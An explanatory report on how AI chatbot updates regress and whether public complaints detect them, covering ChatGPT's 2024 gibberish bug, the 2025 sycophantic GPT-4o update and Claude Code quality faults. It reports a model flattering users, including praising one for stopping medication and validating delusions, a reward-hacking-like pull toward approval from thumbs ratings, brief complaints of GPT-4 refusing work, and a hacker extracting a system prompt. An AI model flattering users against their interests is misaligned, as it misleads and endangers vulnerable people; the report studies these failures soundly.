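# Social media complaint as an early warning of faulty AI model updates

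## How model updates are checked and who notices when they fail

Companies keep changing their AI chatbots long after launch. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, retrain their models, reword the instructions that steer them and replace the software that runs them, sometimes without telling users. A model update is any such change that alters how the product answers. Some updates make the answers worse, and engineers call this a regression. The public first learned of several of the best-known regressions since early 2024 from users' posts and screenshots.

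To tell whether the public noticed a bad update before the developer did, one has to know what the developer's own checks could have detected, and when.

### What can change

The deepest kind of update changes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how this is done for a consumer chatbot. It is a postmortem, a developer's account of what failed and why, on an update to GPT-4o, a model then running in ChatGPT. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, staff trained a base model on examples of good answers, then had it write its own answers, scored them with a set of reward signals, and trained it to favor the kinds that scored well. Teams tested many small adjustments separately before merging them into one candidate. Merging is a weak point because adjustments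 that look fine alone can cause problems in combination, which OpenAI suspects happened in April 2025.

A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, is quicker to change because it needs no training. OpenAI used one as an emergency patch late on a Sunday night that same April. Prompt changes can also make a model worse. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction for Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between tool uses. Combined with other prompt changes, this instruction reduced the quality of Claude Code's code, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

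Faults can also come from the serving system, the hardware and software that run the model and return its answers. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that occurred without any change to the model. A router sent short requests to servers meant for very long ones, and a compiler bug sometimes excluded the most likely next word from consideration.

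Claude Code adds another layer, the harness, which is the program that manages a model's tools, memory and settings. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the harness's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and later that month it changed how the harness discarded old reasoning. Neither change affected developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

All four look the same to users because the product keeps its name but answers differently. Disclosure has varied. Anthropic explained the lower effort setting in a dialog inside the product. OpenAI did not actively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later promised to announce even subtle changes.

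### The checks, in order

OpenAI first checks a model update with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and other areas. It treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness. These evaluations catch faults that someone anticipated. In April 2025, OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree at the expense of truth or the user's interests, although its researchers were working on related problems.

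An evaluation can also miss a fault in the skill it measures. Anthropic's tests in August 2025 did not detect the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The user presumably still loses time when this happens. The word limits in Claude Code passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only when engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

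A bad score does not stop a release by itself, either. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own safety document showed more factual errors than the previous version on all six of its measures, and a fall from 50.4 to 48.2 on its test of health questions. OpenAI released the update and published these results on the same day, so user complaints could not have given it early warning of the problems.

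The second check is hands-on testing by experts, which OpenAI staff call "vibe checks". The experts talk to the candidate model and judge how it feels. They can notice a tone that no existing measure captures, but they report only impressions, which are easily overruled. Some of OpenAI's testers found the April 2025 candidate slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI released it because its other tests looked good. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, his note on the post of the same name, thought this decision was the biggest mistake of the affair.

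Safety evaluations can block a launch. At OpenAI in 2025, they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company also tested for made-up facts and deception, but more to track progress than to block launches, so a model that flattered well-meaning users could pass. OpenAI has since committed to treating such behaviour, including personality, as a reason to block a release.

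The next check, and the first to involve ordinary use, is the A/B test. A small share of users get the new version, and the developer compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures can show whether people like an answer, so they are close to useless for catching a fault that people like. In the April 2025 case, OpenAI had also added thumbs ratings to the reward signals in training, so it relied partly on the same kind of evidence to train the model and then to approve it. A/B tests can also miss a fault that badly affects only a few users, because it barely changes the averages.

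The last check is gradual release. Anthropic sends changes to small "canary" groups first, which should expose faults that appear quickly and affect many people. It misses faults that take time to appear or depend on a second change. The routing error of August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to one Claude model. More than three weeks later, a routine load-balancing change raised that share to 16% in the worst hour. The discarded-reasoning bug of March 2026 appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It had already passed human and automated code review, automated tests and daily use by Anthropic's own staff, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised waiting periods and slower rollouts for any change that might trade quality for other benefits, and wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets.

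A staged release also produces public complaints. In November 2026, OpenAI released a merged version of ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes to a small group of paying users and invited feedback. Some of them complained on Reddit that the product had lost its personality, and TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone* reported their complaints before the wider release due in December.

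### How a complaint forms

Usually one person gets an odd answer and posts a screenshot. Others try the same prompt and post their results, accounts with large followings repeat the complaint, reporters cover it, and somebody at the company reads it. Researchers had described this sequence before ChatGPT existed. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) used the title phrase for the ways ordinary users detect, understand and probe harmful machine behaviour in daily use. They gathered 15 cases from news and social media and studied four closely. They describe an audit as moving from initiation to awareness raising, then to hypothesis and testing, and sometimes to a remedy, though many audits stop early or skip a step.

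On 18 September 2020, a white Twitter user noticed that the site's automatic cropping of a wide picture kept his face and cut out his Black colleague's. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Others posted tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and the crop kept McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody swapped the two men's ties to test whether McConnell's red one was the reason, but the result didn't change. Twitter had tested the algorithm for bias before using it. The company eventually removed it.

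User complaints worked less well in the other three cases. In January 2019 a user pointed out that the same cropping system had cut off two women's heads and centred on their chests. Hardly anyone joined in and nothing came of it; Shen and colleagues offer some guesses as to why but no firm answer. Guests on Booking.com found that the site would not calculate a hotel score below 2.5 out of 10. Their claim was true and easy to test, but it got little publicity. Business owners got a great deal of publicity when they accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to advertise, but they never proved it. These cases show that a widely publicised complaint can lack proof and that a real fault can get little attention, but four cases chosen for their interest cannot show how often either happens. Shen and colleagues call the work exploratory.

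In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) studied what people contribute to such an episode. They collected 17,984 tweets from four cases, sorted 1,800 by hand into five roles and trained a classifier to sort the rest. In the cropping case, 69% of tweets were what they call escalation, mostly emotional reaction. About 10% offered evidence and 6% a hypothesis about the cause. In the Apple Card case, where users accused the card of giving women lower credit limits, 85% of tweets passed on news and links, and 0.3% proposed an explanation. Across the four cases, 86% to 94% of participants posted exactly once. The accounts that posted most often were mostly not the ones that got the most likes and shares.

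Ten thousand complaint posts may contain only a few hundred observations and a handful of ideas about the cause. It is also unclear whether evidence is what gets a response. Nearly three quarters of the tweets about Portrait AI, an app that redrew people of colour as white, supplied evidence, but they appeared over twenty months with little press coverage and no celebrities involved. The developer added an apology to the app's description without fixing the model. Famous people backed the Apple Card complaint, and New York's financial regulator announced an inquiry two days after the first widely read thread. About a year and a half later, the regulator reported that it had found no illegal discrimination.

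Both studies concern social bias in systems that, as far as users knew, were not changing. Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that a single instance can show, such as Google's photo app labelling Black people as gorillas, from faults that can be shown only by comparing many cases. Complaints about updates can involve either kind. When Claude inserted Thai characters into English answers for some users in August 2025, a screenshot was enough to show the fault. A complaint that a chatbot has got worse since last week requires a comparison, which is hard to make because the old version has usually gone and the new one may answer the same prompt differently on each attempt. Twitter's users could keep testing the same image cropper, whereas chatbot users mostly have to rely on their memory of the old version.

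The staff who receive such reports have reasons to both want and dread them. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing. The practitioners turned to users to find problems they would miss themselves and to collect evidence that would win arguments inside the company, but they struggled to turn the reports into something an engineer could act on. Counting votes did not help much, because a majority can outvote the minority that a fault affects.

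### Noticing, admitting and finding the cause

The claim that "users caught it first" conflates three events that can be weeks apart: someone notices that the answers are worse, the developer says publicly that something is wrong, and someone works out which change caused it.

Claude's faults in 2025 show gaps in how failures are noticed. Users began reporting worse answers in early August. Anthropic knew that online complaints were increasing but could not tie them to its recent changes, and when they spiked on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's routine traffic adjustment. By 9 September, Anthropic had acknowledged on its status page faults going back to 5 August, in an entry quoted that day in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), the company announced on 12 September that engineers had identified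 the causes. It published a technical explanation on 17 September.

Users are well placed to notice a faulty update but badly placed to diagnose it. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that two months of complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame. Users can still help with the diagnosis by publicly posting the full prompt, which gives engineers an example they can run. Such posts are useful because Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when its engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. The company credited people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with enabling it to find the 2026 faults.

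A company can fix a faulty update before it knows what went wrong. OpenAI returned ChatGPT to the earlier version of GPT-4o (a rollback) while it was still investigating the problem. A rollback is fairly simple when one recent update is clearly the likely cause, but much harder when several changes overlap.

Each case therefore has four key dates: when the developer shipped the change, when the first known public complaint appeared, when the developer first acknowledged a problem, and when it fixed the problem. All four are less certain than they look. A rollout or a repair can take days. The first complaint may have come earlier than the first one found, because searches miss posts and people delete them. Even careful work can get dates wrong. Li and colleagues date Twitter's apology for its cropping to the day of the first tweet, but the Guardian article they cite for the apology came out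 three days later.

The larger difficulty is that almost everything known about what a company's internal systems detected, and when, comes from the company itself. OpenAI wrote that it spent the two days after the April 2025 release watching "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", and that by Sunday the problem was clear. That wording does not separate what its monitoring showed from what its staff read on social media. Developers also have an interest in appearing alert and in favoring some explanations over others. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, which may well be true, but outsiders cannot check this directly.

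Occasionally, outside evidence can be compared with the official account. Stella Laurenzo's published analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's postmortem did not verify every claim she made, but the symptoms she reported matched it closely.

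## ChatGPT's nonsense answers, February 2024

On Tuesday 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. By the next morning, users had posted many screenshots of the answers on Reddit and X. The problem seemed to affect only GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why*.

Many of the bad answers began well. In *Weird chatgpt bug, typing words without any sense*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, one user had asked whether sheer curtains could hang over blackout curtains. ChatGPT opened with sensible advice about double rods, but odd phrases then appeared, and near the end it wrote "Feast for a surprise. A roll in wonder and command on ship." When the user asked it to find where the answer had gone wrong, it produced more nonsense. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT Meltdown Bug* (2024) reproduces a screenshot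 in which another user asked for a synonym for "overgrown" and ChatGPT repeated "overgrown" dozens of times. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes an apology to a third user that contained the words "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth".

### Hour by hour

OpenAI has given only the day it made the faulty change, not the time, so this section measures time from the company's first public notice. OpenAI's status page entry, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), lists that notice at 11:40 p.m. without a time zone. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes 'off the rails' with gibberish answers* (2024) lists it at 3:40 p.m. Pacific time, so the entry must be in UTC, as are the times below.

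At 23:40 OpenAI wrote: "We are investigating reports of unexpected responses from ChatGPT." At 23:47 it wrote that it had identified the issue and was fixing it.

The earliest public complaint is hard to time exactly. An X user wrote that ChatGPT "just broke", and that its answers started off fine before it got drunk. Popular Science dates this post 20 February. The magazine seems to use UTC dates, because it gives 21 February for a post that Alyssa Vance made while it was still the 20th in the United States. X post IDs encode the time of posting, and hers decodes to 00:10 UTC. If Popular Science does use UTC, the "just broke" post appeared either before OpenAI's notice or within twenty minutes after it.

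Other early complaints can't be timed precisely. In the forum thread, several people described garbled answers before someone pasted OpenAI's 23:47 notice. They probably wrote before OpenAI posted its next notice at 00:59, but could have done so before or after 23:40. ITPro quoted a user whose GPT-4 conversations had been turning into garbage for "about three hours", but nobody recorded when the user wrote this, so it doesn't help to date the start of the fault.

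At 00:59 OpenAI said it was monitoring the situation. Sean McGuire posted a compilation of wild answers at 01:32, judging by the post's ID number, almost two hours after OpenAI's first notice. It was one of the most popular posts of the episode and, according to Know Your Meme, collected 192,000 likes in 19 hours. At 18:30 on the 21st, ChatGPT's X account wrote that the chatbot "went a little off the rails yesterday". OpenAI published its explanation at 01:02 on the 22nd.

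The sources disagree on when the incident ended. OpenAI's status page now marks it resolved at 07:14 UTC on 21 February. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* gave 11:14 a.m. Eastern time, which is 16:14 UTC. A screenshot of the status page from that week, preserved by Know Your Meme, supports Gizmodo with a time of 08:14 Pacific. Know Your Meme misreads this as 8:14 the previous evening and concludes that OpenAI fixed the fault in four and a half hours. The two status page times are exactly nine hours apart, which looks more like a later edit or a conversion error than two separate judgements about when the fault ended.

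Depending on which is right, the incident ran for about seven and a half or sixteen and a half hours after the first notice. Reporters' tests don't settle it. 404 Media's *ChatGPT started speaking gibberish* reported that a test on Wednesday morning, while OpenAI was still "monitoring", found nothing wrong. Gizmodo had no trouble that morning either, though it reported complaints still arriving in the early hours. For many users the fault may have ended well before OpenAI declared it over.

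### How the fault worked

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, which the software represents as a number. The model uses the text so far to score every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, a step that Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes as sampling. The software then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

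To convert the scores to probabilities, the software usually raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose only three words are possible, with scores of 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and just under 2%. Now suppose a faulty calculation gives the third word a score of 5 instead of 1. The first and third words then each have a probability of about 47%, so the model will write the third word almost half the time instead of hardly ever.

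According to OpenAI, "an optimization to the user experience" introduced a bug into sampling, the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The inference kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs) while it answers, produced incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. OpenAI did not mention any change to the model's weights, so the fault was apparently in the serving system. Some of Claude's faults in 2025 were also in sampling, but they affected far fewer requests.

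The model also takes its own earlier words as input when it scores the next one, so one strange word makes further strange words more likely. This would explain why the curtain answer gradually became incoherent and why a Reddit user saw responses begin normally and then "devolve into nonsense".

OpenAI's explanation is four short paragraphs long and leaves much unclear. OpenAI wrote that the model "chose slightly wrong numbers", which could mean that the scores were wrong before the draw or that the software picked the wrong token afterwards. A reader asked a similar question in *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Commenters under *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, suggested that OpenAI had run the calculations with too little precision, or that the code divided by the wrong quantity once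 the number of GPUs changed. Many of the bad answers kept a roughly English sentence structure. That fits distorted scores better than tokens picked from the wrong place in the vocabulary, which would presumably break the grammar at once, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

While the fault was live, a popular guess on Reddit was that OpenAI had changed the temperature, a setting that divides every score before the conversion, so a high temperature gives unlikely words a better chance. At a temperature of 2, the three words in the example above get 67%, 24% and 9%. One user told others that anything over 1.5 was "almost completely unstable". The guess involved the right step in the process, but OpenAI blamed bad arithmetic and did not mention the setting. Among readers of a newsletter by Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of such models, one suspected an A/B test, another thought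 a "glitch token", a token known to set off nonsense, had slipped into the system prompt, and a third supposed that OpenAI had been patching a security hole. The users were right that ChatGPT was broken, but their theories about the cause were mostly wrong. Their mistakes made little difference here, because OpenAI said it had identified the problem seven minutes after its first notice.

### What automatic monitoring could see

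Companies that run online services typically monitor whether the servers respond, how quickly, and what share of requests fail. These measures detect ordinary outages well. OpenAI's *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2024) reports that on 17 June 2024, ChatGPT's error rate rose for more than two hours and at one point most requests failed. Some users got empty answers during that outage, which a program can also detect just by checking their length.

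In February the service was up and returning several paragraphs of text to users' questions, so the faulty answers may not have registered as errors. A program that checks only whether an answer arrived would count both advice about curtains and "a roll in wonder and command on ship" as successes. Gizmodo remarked that OpenAI typically used its status page for outages and heavy traffic, and that a warning about "unexpected responses" was unusual.

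Other automatic checks could have caught it. A program can count answers that repeat one phrase until they hit the length limit, detect a jump in thumbs-down ratings, or send the same simple question every few minutes and compare the replies. OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention any such check, so it is unclear whether the company had none, had some that failed, or had one that worked.

If only machines with "certain GPU configurations" returned wrong numbers, a test question could easily have gone to an unaffected one, and an evaluation before release could have passed for the same reason. One of Marcus's readers had used ChatGPT that day for database queries and Dungeons & Dragons ideas, and found it as useful and overconfident as usual.

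### Whether users were first

The best evidence that users noticed the problem before OpenAI did is the word "reports" in the 23:40 notice. Somebody had evidently told the company that something was wrong, but OpenAI did not say who. The reports could have been posts on Reddit or X, support messages, calls from business customers or notes from its own staff, and only the posts would count as public complaint. OpenAI also never said whether an internal alarm had already gone off.

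OpenAI does not use the word "reports" every time. On 14 August 2026, one of its newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra, began returning some malformed or unexpected answers, and the problem lasted about ten hours. In the notice reproduced in IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was investigating "an issue affecting some customers". OpenAI may therefore have chosen "reports" deliberately in 2024, or the person on duty may equally have typed it without considering the wording. Two notices more than two years apart are weak evidence either way.

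The seven minutes between "investigating" and "identified" are also ambiguous. Engineers who had just released a change might suspect it immediately, and a company can post "identified" once its engineers know what to undo, even if they don't yet know why it failed. Or the engineers might have been working on the problem for some time before anyone posted the first notice, in which case OpenAI found out before 23:40.

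OpenAI declined to expand on its notice for Fast Company, and it referred Popular Science to the status page without answering questions about the cause. Some accounts of when the problem started add no independent evidence. Know Your Meme, for example, says users reported the problem at around 3:40 p.m. Pacific, which is the time of OpenAI's notice.

Users probably saw the fault before OpenAI acknowledged it, since the company was already responding to reports. The evidence can't show whether they saw it before OpenAI knew about it. It also can't show how long any lead was, because the earliest exactly timed complaint, Vance's, came half an hour after the notice.

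### An easy fault to catch

Conditions were nearly ideal for public complaint. OpenAI never said how many people the bug affected, but Gizmodo described it as apparently widespread, and one X user reported it in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies. Developers saw it too. Inquirer's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) quotes one who wrote on OpenAI's forum that it felt as if "my GPT is haunted".

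Users needed no expertise to recognise the fault. A person who knew nothing about curtains could see that the answer about them had gone wrong, and one screenshot was enough to convince others. A few answers needed a closer read, such as one described in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT shortly devolved into an AI mess*, which had proper sentences and plenty of jargon but was nonsense. Any attentive reader could still spot the fault in these, without remembering how ChatGPT had answered the week before.

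Even fake answers did little harm, because the people they fooled were still right that ChatGPT was malfunctioning. One X user got 65,000 likes for a post that presented a speech of hatred from the short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" as ChatGPT's reply to a question about sorting a list. TweakTown's *ChatGPT loses its marbles, talks gibberish, and worries one user* said the post was fake, but found it almost believable next to the real answers.

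Nobody disputed that the garbled answers were real and worse than usual. About three months earlier, users had complained that GPT-4 was getting "lazier" and refusing work it used to do, but a single screenshot of a lazy answer could not prove this. OpenAI replied that it had heard the feedback, that it had not updated the model since 11 November, and that model behaviour "can be unpredictable".

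## The flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it five days later. This fault was harder to judge than the previous year's gibberish because the answers were fluent and many users enjoyed them. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the model before its release.

### From release to rollback

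OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI promised better memory, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". On Friday Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI published no new test scores because the improvements were hard to quantify, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025).

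A user complained, reportedly within ten minutes, that the model behaved like a yes-man. Altman answered "yeah it glazes too much" (slang for praising excessively) and promised a fix. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) dates his reply 25 April, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) covered it the next day. OpenAI therefore first acknowledged the problem on the day it finished the release, before most users had spent much time with the new version.

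Complaints spread over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, about 48 hours after announcing the update, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* reported. He promised some fixes that day and more during the week. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday, three days after the rollout finished, began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back overnight and all users had it by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). PC Gamer wrote that OpenAI had pulled the update 48 hours after release, an interval that better fits Altman's admission.

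OpenAI has not published the wording of its Sunday night patch. The best-known version comes from a hacker called Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt before and after the change. According to his findings, reported by Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, the old prompt contained the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one read: "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, noted that OpenAI had not confirmed this but chose to believe it until somebody denied it.

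The "vibe" line in the prompt, which some readers blamed for the whole problem, may have contributed to it but was probably a small part of the cause. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in the weights and a new instruction can't simply switch it off. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, also considered system prompts too blunt a tool for this, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI replaced the whole model a day after patching the prompt, which suggests that it did not think the patch was enough.

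### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI believes the update's changes, including the thumbs ratings it had added to the reward signals, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI has not said what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose someone describes a bad business idea, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the honest answer 8 and the flattering one 5, while the ratings signal scores them 4 and 9. If the primary signal makes up 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.6 to 5.4. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6. The flattering answer comes out ahead once the ratings make up more than 37.5% of the total. Just below that point, training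 would still favor the honest answer, but one more small change could make it favor the flattering one. Merging several adjustments that each looked harmless could have caused the trouble in this way.

Ratings favour flattery partly because people give them right after reading an answer. Goldman, a reporter at Fortune, had asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline, and it called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer". She admits that this felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. If she had given the answer a thumbs-up in the first minute, the rating would not have reflected these later doubts. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed this kind of mistake, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

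However, if the thumbs-rating signal was new in the April update, it can't explain why people were already complaining about flattery before then. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs ratings in this way before, and Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, read the postmortem the same way. But OpenAI's first statement described using thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, so earlier versions may have learned from them in some weaker form. Other factors may also have contributed. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

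Critics also disagreed with OpenAI about the remedy. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, argued that no reward signal should come from users, because a model trained to win their approval will learn to manipulate them. OpenAI considers user ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Who is right depends on whether developers can reliably balance a biased signal with better ones. OpenAI tried to do this in April and failed without noticing, which supports Shear's worry, but one failure doesn't show that it can't be done.

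### What each check reported

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Staff called the eventual winner HH, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Offline evaluations generally looked good, including those meant to test behaviour, but none tracked sycophancy.

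OpenAI could have built such a test. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and the developer Tim Duffy published another, syco-bench, around the time of the rollback. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman he was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the company's.

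Four employees told the New York Times that users in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the product team treated the share of users who returned each day or week as an important measure of success.

The two main accounts differ about the remaining check, the hands-on testing.

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
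| Basis of the account | The company's own review | Interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous |
| What testers noticed | A change in tone and style; the model "felt" slightly off | The model was too eager to keep talking and praised users over the top |
| Whether anyone named sycophancy | Not explicitly during hands-on testing | Yes, the team responsible for tone set up a Slack channel to discuss it |
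| Why OpenAI released the model | Trial users liked it | Performance metrics outweighed the testers' impressions |

The accounts agree that testers were uneasy and that OpenAI released the update anyway. They don't strictly contradict each other about sycophancy, because a conversation on Slack may not have counted as a formal result of the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't give a date for the Slack channel, though in their story it comes before the release.

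Both accounts may be biased. The employees spoke months later, when the outcome of the update was known, and people often remember their own warnings as clearer than they were. OpenAI looks better if its testers had only a vague feeling than if they had identified the fault. The newspaper's version still seems more likely, because three employees described the Slack channel and OpenAI wrote that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

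Later retellings make the internal warning sound firmer than the original reporting does. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the tone team warned against the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team thought HH felt off and discussed its sycophancy, but not that anyone asked OpenAI to hold it back.

The decision drew heavy criticism even on OpenAI's milder account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that expert testers who think a model seems off should be able to stop its launch until somebody persuades them otherwise. He thought the company certainly shouldn't launch if nobody can explain why the model seems off.

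### Did users find the fault or force a decision?

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday and had decided by Sunday to withdraw it. The model had not changed in that time, but public complaints had grown enormously. OpenAI attributes the decision to user feedback, usage data and other internal signals. The usage data seem unlikely to have prompted it, because people in the trial had come back more often. Some other internal measure may have worsened over the weekend, but OpenAI has not published one. Its first statement did thank "everyone who's spoken up about this".

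The backlash probably forced OpenAI to make a decision about a fault it had already partly recognised. Altman agreed with the complaint on Friday but left the update in place over the weekend, so knowing that the model flattered people too much was evidently not enough to make the company act. The outcry increased the pressure to act. It also showed OpenAI how badly the model could answer people who described dangerous plans or beliefs, which the testers apparently hadn't known.

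OpenAI has shown that it can withdraw an update without such an outcry. In early June 2025 it rolled back a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. In the release notes, OpenAI gave the reason as an increase in "content flags" detected by automated monitoring, and didn't mention complaints. It doesn't define these flags, but they are presumably marks that software puts on messages that may break OpenAI's rules. A program can count them as they arrive. In April OpenAI apparently had no similar count for flattery, so it depended much more on people to tell it how serious the problem was.

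### From annoyance to danger

Many of the examples users shared were funny. ChatGPT told one person that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Another user asked about selling "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift. In the reply, which Willison reproduced, ChatGPT told him that he was selling a feeling rather than poop. The user reported that it also called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000.

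Other screenshots were alarming. One user told ChatGPT that he had stopped taking his medication, and it replied "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). VentureBeat reported that the model praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions, and that another user accused it of openly endorsing terrorism. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* mentioned a case of the model encouraging someone to emotionally abuse their partner. On 27 April an X user reposted a screenshot from Reddit and called GPT-4o "the most misaligned model released to date by anyone".

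After these posts, critics no longer had to argue that the chatbot was too cheerful, which is partly a matter of taste. They could show a single screenshot of it praising a user for stopping medication, and even people who had never used ChatGPT could understand why that looked dangerous.

The screenshots were still weak evidence about the update. They rarely showed a user's custom instructions or what came earlier in the conversation. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) says only that ChatGPT "appeared" to give such answers, including one reassuring a user who had supposedly saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. Some of the prompts were obviously tests or jokes. Such prompts are a reasonable way to look for faults, particularly when the tester publishes the prompt, as the author of the novelty gift idea did.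 But a bad answer from the new version can't show that the previous version would have given a better one.

Asking GPT-4o about its sycophancy did not help detect the problem. BGR's reporter got a denial at first. After having the model search the web for the complaints, the reporter got an acknowledgment that excessive flattery was a serious issue.

OpenAI described the fault in more serious terms as the week went on. On Sunday Altman called the personality "annoying". On Tuesday the company wrote that sycophantic conversations could be unsettling and "cause distress". By Friday 2 May it said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it named mental health and emotional over-reliance as safety concerns. The alarming screenshots may have caused this shift, but OpenAI was also investigating the model that week and could have reached the same view without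 them.

### What the complaints missed

The problem began before the April update. On 18 April, a week before OpenAI finished releasing it, an X user named Craig Weiss wrote that ChatGPT was "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". His post appears in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025). Weiss may have received HH early through the A/B test, whose dates OpenAI has not given, but many other users complained too. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem*, drawing on reporting by Ars Technica, described Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes about GPT-4o's eagerness to please and linked the behaviour to OpenAI's 27 March update.

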